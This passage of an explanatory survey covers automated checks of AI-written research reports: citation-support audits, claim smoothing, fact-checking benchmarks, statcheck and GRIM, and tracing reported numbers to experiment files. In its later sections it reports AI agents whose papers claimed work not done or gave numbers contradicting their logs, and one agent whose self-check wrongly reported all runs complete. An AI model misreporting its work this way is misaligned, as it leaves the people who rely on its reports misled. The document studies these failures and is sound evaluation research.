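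The sixth statement in the example cites a source that does not support it, but another source in the list does. An ordinary support check would report only the bad citation, while the grid also shows which source supports the statement.

Venkit and colleagues tested nine public systems on 303 questions in August 2025 and reported citation accuracy of 40% to 80%. Among the research agents, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 79.1%, You.com's 72.3%, Microsoft Copilot's 62.1% and Perplexity's 58.0%. For Gemini's agent, the score is 50.3% in the paper's table and 40.3% in its text. GPT-5's ordinary search mode scored 31.4%, below the range in the paper's summary.

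Some of the other numbers are hard to reconcile. The table lists 97.5% of the statements by Perplexity's agent as unsupported, yet 58.0% of its citations were accurate, and a citation can be accurate only if the statement is supported. Both figures can probably be right only if most of the accurate citations were on statements that the audit had set aside as irrelevant. GPT-5's agent also scores exactly 87.5% on three different measures, which may be a copying error.

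The support grid depends on about 80,000 verdicts by a language model. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the model's verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with the human labels, which the paper calls moderate. Differences of 20 points between systems may well be real despite that much noise, but no single verdict is reliable enough to act on without checking the source.

### Conclusions stronger than their sources

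Checking citations one at a time can miss a conclusion that overstates the evidence as a whole. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They count a claim as smoothed if it is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence, is supported by some of them, and is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna concluded that generating images as a sequence of tokens, the way language models generate text, looked more promising than a design built around Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. In one paper it cited, on a model called Emu3, people preferred Emu3's images to those of a Stable Diffusion model, but Emu3 scored lower than the same Stable Diffusion model on an automated benchmark. Software checking the citation would pass the claim if it found only the human ratings.

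To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues use a language model to extract a report's main conclusions, usually four to eight. For each conclusion, one agent searches every document the report cites for supporting evidence, and a "skeptic" agent searches the same documents for exceptions, limits and contrary results. The program groups the evidence by topic so that a judge model can compare evidence on the same topic. The judge then scores each conclusion by the smallest change that would make it faithful to the evidence. The scores are 1 for no change, 2 for an added caveat, 3 for a change in scope or certainty, 4 for recasting the conclusion, and 5 for replacing it.

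They tested seven systems on four sets of questions. The table gives the results for the largest set, along with the share of cited pages that each system had opened while writing.

| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% | 1% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% | 74% |
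| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% | Under 1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% | Unknown |

Many of these systems cited pages they had seen mainly in search results. Luna's search tool returned snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which leaves little room for a paper's limitations. The figures for the two Claude models may understate what they read, because Anthropic's search tool returns page content encrypted, so the researchers could not inspect it. Opening pages isn't enough either, since QUEST opened most of its sources but received only extracts that another model had selected to suit its stated goal.

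The researchers then gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited, and told them to state the conditions of each result and to mention disagreements. The share of claims scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either the documents or the instructions alone had a much smaller effect.

The ranking of systems is more trustworthy than the percentages. Two of the researchers scored 73 claims by hand, and the judge, GPT-5, agreed with one of them about as often as the two agreed with each other. But that researcher gave 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored 3 or more, so by the researcher's scores, over a third of GPT-5's warnings would have been false alarms. Two other judge models ranked the three systems in the sample in the same order but gave them higher scores. Luna averaged 1.71 with GPT-5 as judge and 2.88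 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Smoothing may be hard for faster tools to catch. In *Lab Notes*, Sadeghi and Khajavi describe CiteVerify, which the research organisation FirstPrinciples built to check its own AI-written physics reports. It removes references that it can't verify, then compares each claim with the abstract of the cited paper, and reads the full text only if the abstract doesn't settle the matter. Checking each pair of claim and source takes about five seconds. In its latest configuration, it found 86 contradictions among 4,611 pairs. In a typical failure, the source supported only a narrower statement than the report made. But an abstract can leave out the conditions of a result, and a claim that matches such an abstract would pass without the checker reading the full paper.

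### What a perfect support check would miss

Even a perfect support check would pass mistakes copied from a source, and these can spread widely. Mocan and colleagues recall a 2009 study by Steven Greenberg, who traced how an unsubstantiated claim about muscle damage gained authority through repeated citation in a network of 242 papers. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) showed that one misleading document can lead a research agent to a false conclusion in its final report. The check would also pass a figure that was right when the source appeared but that newer data has since replaced.

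The check would also miss evidence that the agent left out. Singha Roy and colleagues' skeptic agent looks for contrary findings only in documents the report cites, so a research agent that cites only favourable studies could score well. In Venkit and colleagues' audit, 55% to 95% of the research agents' answers to debate questions presented only one side.

An ordinary support check also skips claims without citations. The Perplexity and Gemini agents in that audit gave about one citation for every five statements, so the check would miss most of what they wrote. Venkit and colleagues partly address this by comparing uncited statements with all the listed sources. A developer who tracked only citation accuracy could raise the score by training an agent to omit citations from sentences with uncertain support.

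## How accurate is claim-by-claim fact-checking on long reports?

A fact check searches for its own evidence, so it can catch uncited errors and mistakes copied from sources, which a support check misses. In the most demanding test so far on deep research reports, the best system gave the right verdict on 87% of sentences. Several older, better-known systems did worse than a program that marked every sentence correct.

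### One sentence through the pipeline

One report in Huang and colleagues' DeepFact study is about language learning. A simplified version of one of its sentences reads: "That study tested 245 Duolingo users, and grit was one of several things linked to better listening, along with motivation and age." Grit here means persistence in learning a language.

Most fact-checkers handle such a sentence in five steps. A language model first splits it into four claims: the study tested 245 Duolingo users, and grit, motivation and age were each linked to better listening. The model then writes the study's author and year into each claim, because a search engine can't tell which study "that study" means. Next, the program searches for evidence on each claim. A model compares the claim with the results and labels it supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Finally, the program combines the labels. Under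 Huang and colleagues' rule, the sentence takes the worst label among its claims.

Splitting a sentence into claims shows the reader which part is wrong, but it also gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the judging model wrongly rejects one true claim in five. If its mistakes are independent, all four claims will pass in only 41% of true four-claim sentences (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

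### From Wikipedia to web search

The pipeline took shape in *FActScore* (2023), for which Min, Krishna and colleagues asked three AI systems to write short biographies of 183 people. Freelancers divided each biography into atomic facts and looked them up in Wikipedia. A text's FActScore is the share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports. InstructGPT scored 42%, ChatGPT 58% and Perplexity's search-based system 71%. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 facts and 40% of those sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Accuracy also fell towards the end of the biographies, although they were only 110 to 155 words long.

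The freelancers cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built a program to do the same checking. The score it gave a model came within about 2 percentage points of the freelancers' score. That gap can understate how often the program misjudges individual facts, because opposite errors cancel out. If it wrongly passes ten facts and wrongly rejects ten others, the score stays the same despite 20 wrong verdicts.

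The method used by Min and colleagues assumes that people would agree on whether the source supports each fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose to check biographies against Wikipedia because this roughly meets those conditions. A research report on a topic such as HIV prevention meets none of them.

In 2024 Wei and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with Google searches in SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for invented content, gives accuracy, accessibility and timeliness as the reasons for using a search engine. SAFE also added steps to rewrite vague claims and discard irrelevant ones.

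SAFE still tried to check everything. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that it extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and split one phrase about Napoleon's house on St Helena into four overlapping claims, the first being that the house is a place. Their system, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. It reads up to three sentences before the target sentence and one after it to work out what words such as "he" refer to. In 360 comparisons of the two systems' claims, human raters preferred SAFE's only 26 times.

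SAFE and VeriScore both report a score called F1@K, which rewards length as well as accuracy. *K* is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. If *P* is the share of claims that the evidence supports, and *R* is the number of supported claims divided by *K* (capped at 1), the score is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). If *K* is 40, an answer with 16 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.53, and one with 40 out of 50 scores 0.89, though 80% of the claims in each are supported. The score suits its purpose of comparing AI models, but someone checking a single report needs a list of the doubtful claims instead.

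### What splitting loses

Some claims cannot be split without changing their meaning. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that a win at the 1968 karate championships solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm the win and the reputation separately without establishing that the win solidified the reputation. Similarly, a false version of the Duolingo sentence might call grit the main factor in listening scores. If the splitter reduces this to "grit affected listening scores", the checker will find support for the weaker claim and pass the false sentence.

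Splitting a sentence into claims can also remove context needed to check them. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the splitter produces only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find him opposing rules in healthcare, and the checker will wrongly call the claim false. Missing context can also lead the checker to accept a claim by mistake. A sentence calling a man named Miller the architect of President Trump's immigration policies might become "Miller has been described as an architect", which the checker could accept after finding a page about a building designer.

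Metropolitansky and Larson of Microsoft Research built Claimify to reduce such losses. It first removes the unverifiable parts of a sentence. It then looks for ambiguous wording and checks whether readers would agree on its meaning in context. If not, Claimify drops the sentence, which happened to at most 5.4% of sentences. Otherwise it splits the sentence into claims and adds missing context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets show which words Claimify inferred.

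The two researchers compared Claimify with other splitters on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The last column of the table shows how often missing context made no difference to a claim's verdict. To measure this, a model rewrote each claim with all the context it could add, and the program checked whether both versions got the same verdict from a Google search.

| Splitter | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details captured | Claims safe from missing context |
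|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |

VeriScore avoids trivial claims but misses 44% of the details worth checking. Claimify's main advance is that it captures about as many details as SAFE with far fewer trivial claims. Its lead on context is only about two points, and for 11.5% of its claims, the version with fuller context got the opposite verdict. Removing the step that looks for ambiguous wording made no measurable difference to the context score, so that step does not seem to fix the problem it targets.

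Missing dates are especially hard for Claimify. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous word, but nobody can check it without knowing the year. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a newer method that makes the model note how the parts of a sentence relate before splitting it, and keep those relationships in the claims. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by judging whole sentences and giving the checker the full report as context.

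### A test with hidden answers

Huang and colleagues needed correct labels to score checkers on deep research reports, so they recruited doctoral students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, each with a first-author, peer-reviewed paper in the area. Each student wrote six research questions, three research agents produced reports on them, and the student chose the report from each agent that they felt most confident judging. These 15 reports supplied 621 test claims, weighted towards claims that were central to the report or looked doubtful. The team itself labelled another 323 claims from five computer science reports, for a total of 944 claims from 20 reports.

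The team hid 143 claims with known answers among the 621. It made 120 of these by putting an error into a genuine sentence. In one altered version of the Duolingo sentence, grit was the primary factor and motivation and age had little influence. Another error changed a rate of about one resistance gene per 1,000 soil bacteria to one per 300. The other 23 claims were narrow statements that the team had confirmed against their sources. The students knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

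The students judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8%. Labelling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, because 120 of them were planted errors. The students were too trusting and accepted at least 33 of those errors as true, even though the reports covered their own specialities.

In three further rounds, the students reviewed an AI agent's verdicts and evidence on the same claims. They did not know how good the agent was, and the team told them that both the agent and their own labels could be wrong. The agents improved from round to round, and the students' accuracy rose to 80%, then 86%, then 90.9%.

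In the first of these rounds, students switched to the right answer in four out of five cases where they had been wrong and the agent was right, and they kept the right answer in five out of six cases where they had been right and the agent was wrong. But the student and the agent were both wrong on 11% of the claims, and the students corrected none of those. The study had no group that rechecked the claims without an agent's evidence, so some of the improvement may come from looking at the same sentences a second, third and fourth time.

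### Snippets and whole documents

Huang and colleagues then ran existing checkers and their own, DeepFact-Eval, on the 621 claims. All the checkers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 except in the last row. "Unsupported" again includes inconclusive sentences.

| Checker | Accuracy | Sound sentences it flagged | Sentences it passed that were unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 63.0% | 28.1% |
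| SAFE | 55.9% | 59.4% | 23.7% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 41.7% | 30.8% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1.1% | 33.3% |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims together | 76.3% | 11.0% | 23.6% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 11.8% | 14.3% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8.1% | 12.1% |

By the study's counts, about 59% of the test sentences are sound, so a program that passed every sentence would score about 59%. That is slightly higher than the scores of VeriScore, SAFE and FIRE (which repeats its search until its confidence is high enough). These three do catch errors, but they raise so many false alarms that the real errors are hard to pick out.

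The three checkers probably did poorly in part because of how Huang and colleagues scored them. The checkers judge atomic claims, but the scoring combined those verdicts into one per sentence, so wrongly doubting one claim was enough to flag a sound sentence. SAFE passed 40.6% of sound sentences, about the share that a checker would pass if it doubted one in five true claims and each sentence contained four.

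The larger problem is that the evidence is often missing. VeriScore, for example, searches Google for the claim itself and reads the titles and snippets (the few lines of text shown with each result) of up to ten results. This works for a date of birth but fails for one of Song and colleagues' examples, the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, because no snippet mentions the stuffed tigers and the era together. When human annotators judged 320 claims from such search results, they could confirm only 55% and contradict 3%. Most of the rest were inconclusive because the results did not mention some part of the claim or the connection between its parts. A better judging model would not help much when the search results lack the evidence.

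Claims in expert reports are harder to check because a paper rarely contains one sentence that matches the claim. The support may be partly in the methods and partly in a table, so a checker that reads only snippets finds no match and marks the claim as unsupported.

By contrast, GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking, flags almost nothing, because it accepts sources as support just for being on the same topic. A third of the sentences it passes are unsupported. Letting it search more deeply raised its cost by more than half and slightly lowered its accuracy.

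DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report to understand the claim, writes up to five search queries, and retrieves full documents. A cheaper model summarises each one. The agent then looks in each document for answers to specific questions, because a summary may leave out a detail needed to judge the claim, such as which patients took part in a trial. If it still lacks enough evidence, it searches once more before giving a verdict.

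Claim-by-claim checking is expensive. With GPT-4.1, it costs $1.16 per claim, or $0.21 if the agent checks ten related claims together. Grouping claims this way raises the share of passed sentences that are unsupported from 14% to 24%, while the share of sound sentences flagged stays at about 11%.

On a report with 270 sound claims and 30 wrong ones, the GPT-5 version would raise about 22 false alarms at its error rates. Judging from its published precision and recall, it would catch roughly 24 of the errors, so about half of its flags would be right. SAFE would raise about 160 false alarms on the same report. Current models may do better than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, since replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 raised accuracy by four points.

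The remaining mistakes are often small details inside long sentences. One report described several question sets, including Natural Questions, as "multi-hop", meaning that each answer requires combining several facts. DeepFact-Eval confirmed that the cited paper used these sets and accepted the sentence. The specialist marked it contradicted because most answers in Natural Questions need only one fact. Under the study's rule, this minor error counts as much as an invented trial.

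### Claims without citations

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, fact-checked 900 reports, 100 from each of nine commercial research systems. Their checker divides a report into segments and extracts statements involving things like numbers, dates, events and people, with or without a citation. An agent running on GPT-5-mini searches the web to check each statement and labels it right, wrong or unknown.

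| System | Statements per report | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 57.9 | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0 | 77% | 5% | 19% |
| OpenAI | 46.0 | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.3 | 61% | 11% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 59% | 15% | 26% |

For every system, more statements were labeled unknown than wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that weak grounding is a greater risk than error. They may be right, but an unknown label can also mean that the search failed, as it often does for the snippet-based checkers. Either way, the reader still has to check between 14% and 29% of the extracted statements.

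The extraction step probably also misses a lot. OpenAI's reports averaged about 41,000 characters, or several thousand words, yet yielded only 46 statements each. Luo and colleagues found at least that many claims in investment memos of around 1,000 words. Explanations and comparisons that contain no name or number may never be checked.

To check claims that have no citations of their own, *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to identify the earlier sentences that each sentence depends on, even if they are in another section. It then checks the sentence against its own citations and all the citations of those earlier sentences.

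The report on language learning describes several studies, with links, and then states without a citation that no findings so far contradict the idea that grit helps listening. DEER's method could link this sentence to those studies and confirm that they agree with it. But the sentence is about all findings, and DEER, like a support check, checks only the report's own sources, so it would miss any contradictory study the report left out.

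In DEER, Han and colleagues sort claims into six types to decide which ones to check, including claims with citations, claims supported elsewhere in the report, and claims that are structural, unverifiable or without any identifiable support. With GPT-5-mini, the extraction step found 92% of the claims in a human-made reference list, as judged by a language model. Sorting was much weaker, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 69 out of 100, and a claim sorted into the wrong type may never get checked. Verification reached an F1 score of 92 when the model judged 20 claims at a time, compared with 87 when it judged them one by one. Grouping claims helped in DEER but hurt in DeepFact, perhaps because DEER's checker already has the cited documents and does not need to search for each claim.

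A developer can also limit checking to the claims that matter most. In its first round of grading, *CompareDR* lets the judge request at most one narrow fact check per criterion, and only if the result could change the score. This reduces the work but leaves most of the report unchecked. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found no benchmark that follows the whole chain from a claim to its citation, to the passage in the source, to the source's reliability.

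### When the answer key is wrong

All these accuracy figures depend on human labels, and the students' 60.8% suggests that such labels contain many errors. Wang and colleagues found the same problem on a smaller scale, with a checker that agreed with four experts on 73% of 80 statements. An expert re-examined 20 of the disputed statements with help from GPT-5.2 and judged the checker right on 70% of them. The re-examination may have favoured the checker, because an AI model assisted with it and because it covered only disputes, which left any mistakes shared by the checker and the experts uncorrected.

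Older test sets have similar faults. SciFact, a set of labeled scientific claims, marks as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study behind the label found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but other evidence ties a rare variant to higher risk. DeepFact-Eval rated the claim false, which counted as an error under SciFact's label. Huang and colleagues checked all 29 disagreements between DeepFact-Eval and SciFact and found that in 12 the quoted evidence did not support the label. They then raised DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. The higher figure is uncertain because it relies partly on ten disputes that experts could resolve, and the experts sided with DeepFact-Eval in four of them.

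Their remedy, which they call Audit-then-Score, is to keep the labels open to revision. When a new checker disagrees with the current label, it must submit its verdict and evidence. An auditor, either a person or another AI agent, compares this evidence with the reasons on file and changes the label if the new case is stronger. The checker receives its score only after this audit. Each version of the labels is numbered so that researchers can tell which one a result refers to.

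The number of claims that needed a specialist's attention fell from 621 at the start to 361, 247 and 182 in the later rounds of revision, and the first round took about two thirds of the expert time. Building the whole set still took over 400 hours of expert work.

The procedure may also have made DeepFact-Eval's scores of 83.4% and 87.2% somewhat too high. DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1 and then GPT-5, supplied the evidence in the last two rounds, and the students revised their labels after reading its arguments. Huang and colleagues then scored the same two versions against the revised labels. If a student accepted a wrong argument, the agent's mistake now counts as a correct answer. The 143 hidden claims don't have this problem because the team fixed their answers in advance, but they make up less than a quarter of the test. SAFE and VeriScore had no part in shaping the labels, so their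 scores don't carry this risk. The team acknowledges that repeated updates could fit the labels to the habits of the checkers and auditors, and plans a new expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

Some labels need revising because the evidence changes. SciFact labels as true the claim that medication for attention deficit disorder does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. Research up to 2011 supported this, but later studies with longer follow-up reported a modest rise in cardiovascular disease. A checker that searches the current literature will correctly label the claim differently.

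### Claims that nobody has made before

These fact-checkers compare claims with published work. Huang and colleagues liken theirs to an expert literature reviewer rather than a laboratory scientist, because it can't run an experiment or a simulation when published sources don't address a claim or disagree about it.

If a research agent analyses a new dataset and reports that a drug works better in older patients, a literature search will find nothing that confirms or refutes the result. The proper label is "inconclusive", but most of these tests merge it with "contradicted" into a single category of unsupported claims, so a true discovery and an invented number would get the same flag. The checker may also mislead readers by calling the new result false if it finds older studies that suggest the opposite. In a paper meant to report something new, a literature search is therefore least able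 to judge the most important claims, and checking them means going back to the data and the calculations.

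## Can the numbers be recomputed or traced to their origin?

Software can recompute a number if the document prints the figures used to calculate it, and it can trace a number to its origin if it has the files from the analysis. Both checks take few resources to run, but each covers only part of a document. In a 2026 test on papers written by AI agents, a tracing program confirmed the origin of only 23% of the numbers it examined, though about nine in ten of its confirmations were right.

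### Recomputing a p-value

Suppose a paper reports that a training course raised scores, with "t(28) = 1.80, p = .03". The *t*-value measures the size of the difference relative to the noise in the data. The 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the number of participants. The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the course had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if *p* is below .05.

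A program can check the result without any data, because the *t*-value and the degrees of freedom determine *p*. With a *t*-value of 1.80 and 28 degrees of freedom, *p* is about .08 if the test allows for a difference in either direction, as most do. The result is not significant, so the paper's conclusion doesn't follow from its figures. The check doesn't show whether the mistake is in the *t*-value or in *p*.

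statcheck, a free program, does this for every result it can find. It converts the article to plain text, searches for results in the format of the American Psychological Association (APA), recalculates each *p* and compares it with the printed one. It also allows for rounding. A printed *t* of 2.0 could be anything from 1.95 to 2.05, so statcheck accepts "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05" although *p* for exactly 2.0 is .055. If the article mentions one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in one direction only, statcheck also tries half the recalculated value. Half of .08 is .04, so it would still flag the training course.

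Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles, and it could read results in 54% of them. About half of those articles contained at least one inconsistent *p*-value, and one in eight contained an error that may have changed a conclusion.

Whether statcheck can read a result depends heavily on reporting style. It misses results that have an extra figure, such as an effect size, between the test statistic and *p*, and it misses most results in tables. It read 67.5% of the results that people had collected by hand from 49 articles. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* cites a similar comparison in which it read 58%. Few journals outside psychology use the APA format, and market reports rarely print test statistics. However, telling an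 AI writer to put every test result in a format that statcheck reads would remove much of this limitation for new documents.

False alarms come mostly from legitimate adjustments. A researcher who runs three tests may multiply each *p*-value by three to allow for the extra chances of getting a significant result by chance. If the unadjusted value is .01, the paper correctly prints .03, and statcheck flags it. Nuijten and colleagues thought such corrections were rare, because only 0.3% of the articles they checked contained the word "Bonferroni", the name of a common correction.

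In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Nuijten puts statcheck's accuracy at 96.2% to 99.9%, depending on the settings. A critic replied in the comments with counts from one version of the test: 29 correct flags, 19 false alarms, 5 misses and 632 results rightly passed. By those counts statcheck was 96% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would have been 95% accurate, and only 60% of statcheck's flags were right. The critic also estimated that the corrections behind many false alarms are about 50 times as common as Nuijten and colleagues first believed. An author can still check a few flags in minutes, since each one identifies a single line and gives the recalculated value.

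### Averages that cannot occur

If 20 people answer a question on a scale of whole numbers, their answers add up to a whole number. An average of 3.47 would need a total of 69.4. The nearest possible totals, 69 and 70, give averages of 3.45 and 3.50, so no set of 20 answers can produce 3.47. The GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", checks reported averages this way.

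GRIM works best on small groups. If an average is reported to two decimals, 20 answers can produce only 20 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals, so the test would catch about 80% of random errors in the decimals. With 90 answers, it would catch about 10%, and with 100 or more it catches nothing. *The GRIM Test* describes a trial on 260 recent psychology articles. Only 71 contained averages the test could check, and 36 of those had at least one impossible average. The researchers asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets, all of which confirmed an error.

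An average may look impossible only because the reader has the wrong number of answers. If one of the 20 participants skipped the question, the remaining 19 could have a total of 66, which gives an average of 3.47. If each score is the average of two questions, there are 40 answers, and a total of 139 gives 3.475, which rounds to 3.48 under the usual rule but to 3.47 if the software rounds down. *Statistical heartburn*, which applied GRIM to four papers from a Cornell University food laboratory, accepts either rounding in such cases. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a commentary, collects examples of people misapplying the test in public criticism of papers. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, warn that such an anomaly is never enough to show misconduct.

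### Totals, percentages and tables

Business and financial reports seldom contain *p*-values, but they are full of totals, shares and growth rates that a program can recalculate. For example, a report might list revenue growth of 12%, from $122 million to $135 million. Those amounts give an increase of 10.7%. Because both are rounded to the nearest million, the true increase could be anywhere from 9.8% to 11.5%, but not 12%.

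Totals need the same allowance for rounding. If a table gives revenue of 41, 36 and 58 million for three regions, the rows add up to 135 million, but a printed total of 136 million may also be correct because each row can be off by up to half a million. A checker that ignored this would flag many sound tables. Checkers can also compare the table with the text. A sentence saying that the second region supplied 30% of revenue would be wrong, since 36 out of 135 is 27%.

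The arithmetic takes almost no compute, but the program first has to work out which numbers belong together. "Revenue" may mean quarterly revenue in the text and full-year revenue in the table, and "margins rose 5%" may mean five percentage points. A language model can make these matches, but its mistakes lead to false alarms or missed errors.

Some projects give the whole task to language models. heise's *No more calculation errors?* describes two, the Black Spatula Project and YesNoError, which look for mistakes in research papers, including wrong calculations. Analysing a paper costs from 15 cents to several dollars, depending on its length and the number of queries. The Black Spatula Project reportedly has a false alarm rate of about 10%. If that means one warning in ten is wrong, the rate is good, but it doesn't measure how many errors the models miss, and a person still has to confirm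 each warning.

A document can pass every check of this kind and still report a meaningless number. The AI system AutoResearchClaw wrote a paper that gave its method a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark that runs from 0 to 1. The paper defined its own measure, compared the method with a baseline that scored 1,537,927.99, and drew sensible conclusions from the difference. The figures agreed with one another, but they were not the benchmark's scores, and a checker has to look outside the paper to discover this.

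### Papers that do not match their files

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents' papers match the work behind them. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. They also set out what a successful follow-up would have to show. Nine agents attempted all 15. For each one, an agent received the original paper with its code and data, had no time limit, and submitted a new paper with its own code and logs.

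A grading agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then inspected the files and answered a list of questions about each submission. Some were about integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper trace to a log. The agent graded every submission four times, and an answer counted as a pass only if at least three gradings agreed on it.

Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity audit. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. None of the other six agents' submissions passed. A submission fails the audit if it fails a single question. If it needed to pass only 90% of the questions, 31 submissions would have passed, all from the same three agents. No submission met every condition the scientists had set.

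Of the 114 submissions that failed, 90 had a mismatch between the paper and its code, 85 gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. A submission could have more than one of these problems.

The agents' own checks did not prevent this. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 the agent had been too lenient in checking itself. In one case Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. Claude then wrote a program to confirm that all the runs had finished, but the program took its list of runs from the launch script, so it reported 41 out of 41 complete although four planned runs had never started. A completeness check needs a list that doesn't come from the step it is checking.

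In this benchmark, at least, working longer without supervision did not itself make the papers unreliable. *Beyond fabrication*, which reanalysed the benchmark's released files, found that the median run took 2.3 hours for submissions that passed the integrity audit and 9.2 hours for those that failed. But the slowest agents were also among the weakest, and run time made no measurable difference once the analysis accounted for the agent and the problem.

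### Real numbers in the wrong place

The audit shows that a submission failed but not whether the agent invented its numbers. *Beyond fabrication* investigates this with hand labels for 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction mistakes rather than results. Among the remaining 211, the files supported 158 as stated, 47 were the misplaced values described earlier, and six had no source in the files.

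The researchers deliberately sampled many numbers that a program had already confirmed. After correcting for this, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are real values in the wrong place. The table gives some of their examples.

| Number | What the paper said it was | What it was in the files |
|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | Error of the proposed method | Standard deviation, a measure of spread, from a different run |
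| 0.9992 | Accuracy of the proposed method's final state | The same measure for the baseline |
| 0.144 | Error of one comparison model | Error of a different model |
| 1.57 | Factor by which a quantum circuit grew | Seconds taken by one step |
| 0.1000 | Result of a trained model | A training setting |

The agent didn't necessarily make up the six numbers without a source. Some came from earlier literature, and it seems to have calculated others while writing but not saved them.

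One weakness of the labels is that both annotators belong to the research team. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled, but only after the first annotator had revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers, 25% of the labels changed, always to "wrong source", so the study may undercount misplaced numbers. Six cases of invention are also too few to show how common invention is elsewhere.

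### Finding a number is not enough

Searching the agent's files for a number was a nearly useless test of whether the number was supported. On the two labelled samples, it accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. A long run leaves thousands of numbers in its files, and many of them match by chance. When the researchers altered numbers slightly so that they were certainly wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still appeared somewhere in the files.

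Their own checker also compares the words around each number. It extracts every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. The context is the surrounding 160 characters for a number in a sentence, and the row label, column header and caption for a number in a table. The checker takes evidence only from files the experiments produced, such as logs and spreadsheets, where each value also has a context, like its column header.

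The checker finds every value in the files that rounds to the printed number and scores how well the two contexts match:

*score* = shared words ÷ √(words in either context × words in the paper's context)

Suppose a sentence has ten relevant words, the label in the file has four, and three appear in both. Together they have 11 different words, so the score is 3 ÷ √(11 × 10), or 0.29. The best match must score at least 0.12.

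Next the checker repeats the search with ten decoys, which are wrong numbers close to the real one. For 0.8749, they run from 0.8739 to 0.8759 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out 0.8749. The checker certifies the number only if it scores higher than every decoy. This guards against false matches in files full of similar results with similar labels, where the search would find a plausible match for almost any number.

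One paper stated that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The files contained the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the checker certified the number. For the 0.1000 in the table above, the files contained 24 matching values, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify it.

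The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and the annotators agreed with 78 of these (92%). On submissions set aside for a final test, the annotators agreed with 27 out of 29. Most of this precision comes from comparing contexts, which reduces the most common errors in these papers. The decoys did not raise precision on the labelled numbers, but they cut the share of deliberately altered numbers that the checker certified from 19% to 1.3%. The decoys would matter more if an agent invented its results.

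### Why the checker covers so little

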